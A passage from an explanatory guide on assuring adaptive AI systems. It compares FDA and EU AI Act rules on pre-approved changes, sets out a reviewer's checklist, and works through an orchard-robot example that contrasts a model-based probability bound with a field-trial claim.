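| FDA guidance on change plans | Final guidance, not binding; December 2024 | Mainly statistics: tests with acceptance criteria set in advance | Manufacturers can make the changes in an authorised plan without a new application |
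| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with most duties for high-risk systems still to apply | Statistics and argument: tests against thresholds set in advance, and documented risk management | Changes planned and documented at the first assessment don't trigger a new one |

None of the five requires a formal proof, though a developer can offer one as evidence. They also set no general threshold, such as 0.90, so the developer has to propose one and defend it.

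The FDA and the AI Act both let a reviewer approve a range of changes in advance. Advance approval suits an adaptation manager that switches between verified settings, because the engineers can list the settings and the evidence for each. It suits nightly retraining only if the plan specifies a test that every new detector has to pass, for example at most 30 misses on 1,000 fresh images of people. The plan must also specify who will label those images.

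If a high-risk system keeps learning, the AI Act also requires its provider to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. The robot could easily create one by retraining only on images in which it had detected someone, because the people it missed would never enter the training data.

### The reviewer's questions

A reviewer can ask the following questions in order. A bad answer to an early question usually makes the later answers irrelevant, because they will be about the wrong event or the wrong system.

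| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What event does the probability describe, and over what period? | The formula counts outcomes as successes that the users would call failures |
| 2. Which configurations and software versions does it cover? | "The system", although the system changes itself |
| 3. Where do the model's numbers come from? | Single values without ranges, or data from another configuration |
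| 4. What would the data look like if the model's structure were wrong? | Nobody knows, or the team offers more of the same data |
| 5. What did the tool return, and what limits its error? | One number from the default settings |
| 6. What evidence doesn't depend on the model? | Only simulations of that same model |
| 7. What would end the guarantee, and what would the system do then? | Monitoring with no threshold and no fallback |

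Question 4 separates strong cases from weak ones better than the other questions do, because a team can answer it only after seriously considering that it might be wrong. For the robot, a team could answer well by saying that second picks would fail more often than first picks, then giving the counts for both.

### "At least 0.90, verified"

Suppose the reviewer receives the claim "the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.90, verified", supported by 10,000 trials each of positioning and picking.

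The claim sets no deadline for "succeeds", doesn't exclude bruised fruit, and doesn't specify *r*. With the ranges from those trials, the lower bound is 0.891 at *r* = 0.8, so nobody has verified 0.90 for that setting. For constant retrying, the bound is 0.923.

If one fruit in ten is hidden, the true figure for constant retrying is 0.917. The requirement holds, but the "proved" bound of 0.923 is wrong. The camera's false alarms are worse, because a robot that abandons the fruit at every alarm succeeds with probability only 0.867 even in the original chain. The evidence so far justifies this wording:

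> In a model where failed picks are independent and nothing interrupts the robot, a robot that always retries eventually gets each fruit with probability at least 0.923. The ranges used to calculate this figure have 95% confidence.

That is a respectable result, but it isn't about the orchard. For a claim about the orchard, the grower could have the robot wait until each alarm clears, and then run a field trial of 1,000 independently chosen fruits. If the robot gets 917 of them, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit at 95% confidence is 0.901. This would justify a different claim:

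> In a field trial of 1,000 fruits, this version of the robot, which always retried, picked 917. With 95% confidence, it picks at least 90% of the fruit in this orchard under the conditions of the trial.

The second claim is more useful to the grower, even though it includes no proof and doesn't use the word "verified". It covers the hidden fruit even if nobody knows about it, and it can cover bruising if the grower counts only undamaged fruit. However, the robot could fail the trial by chance. With a true success probability of 0.917, it would reach the necessary 916 successes only about 59% of the time. If the trial used about 2,400 fruits, the same robot would pass about 90% of the time.

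The model is still useful for predicting what happens when a setting changes, which the trial can't do. If the manager later returns to *r* = 0.8, the second claim no longer applies, but a model that includes the hidden fruit predicts 0.871.

Neither claim covers the safety of people near the robot, and the hazard bound exceeds its limit if the robot waits for alarms to clear. The reviewer could therefore accept the second claim about picking but should not let the robot work while people are in the rows. To change that decision, the grower would need a longer test of the proximity sensor and an actual count of how often people come within reach.
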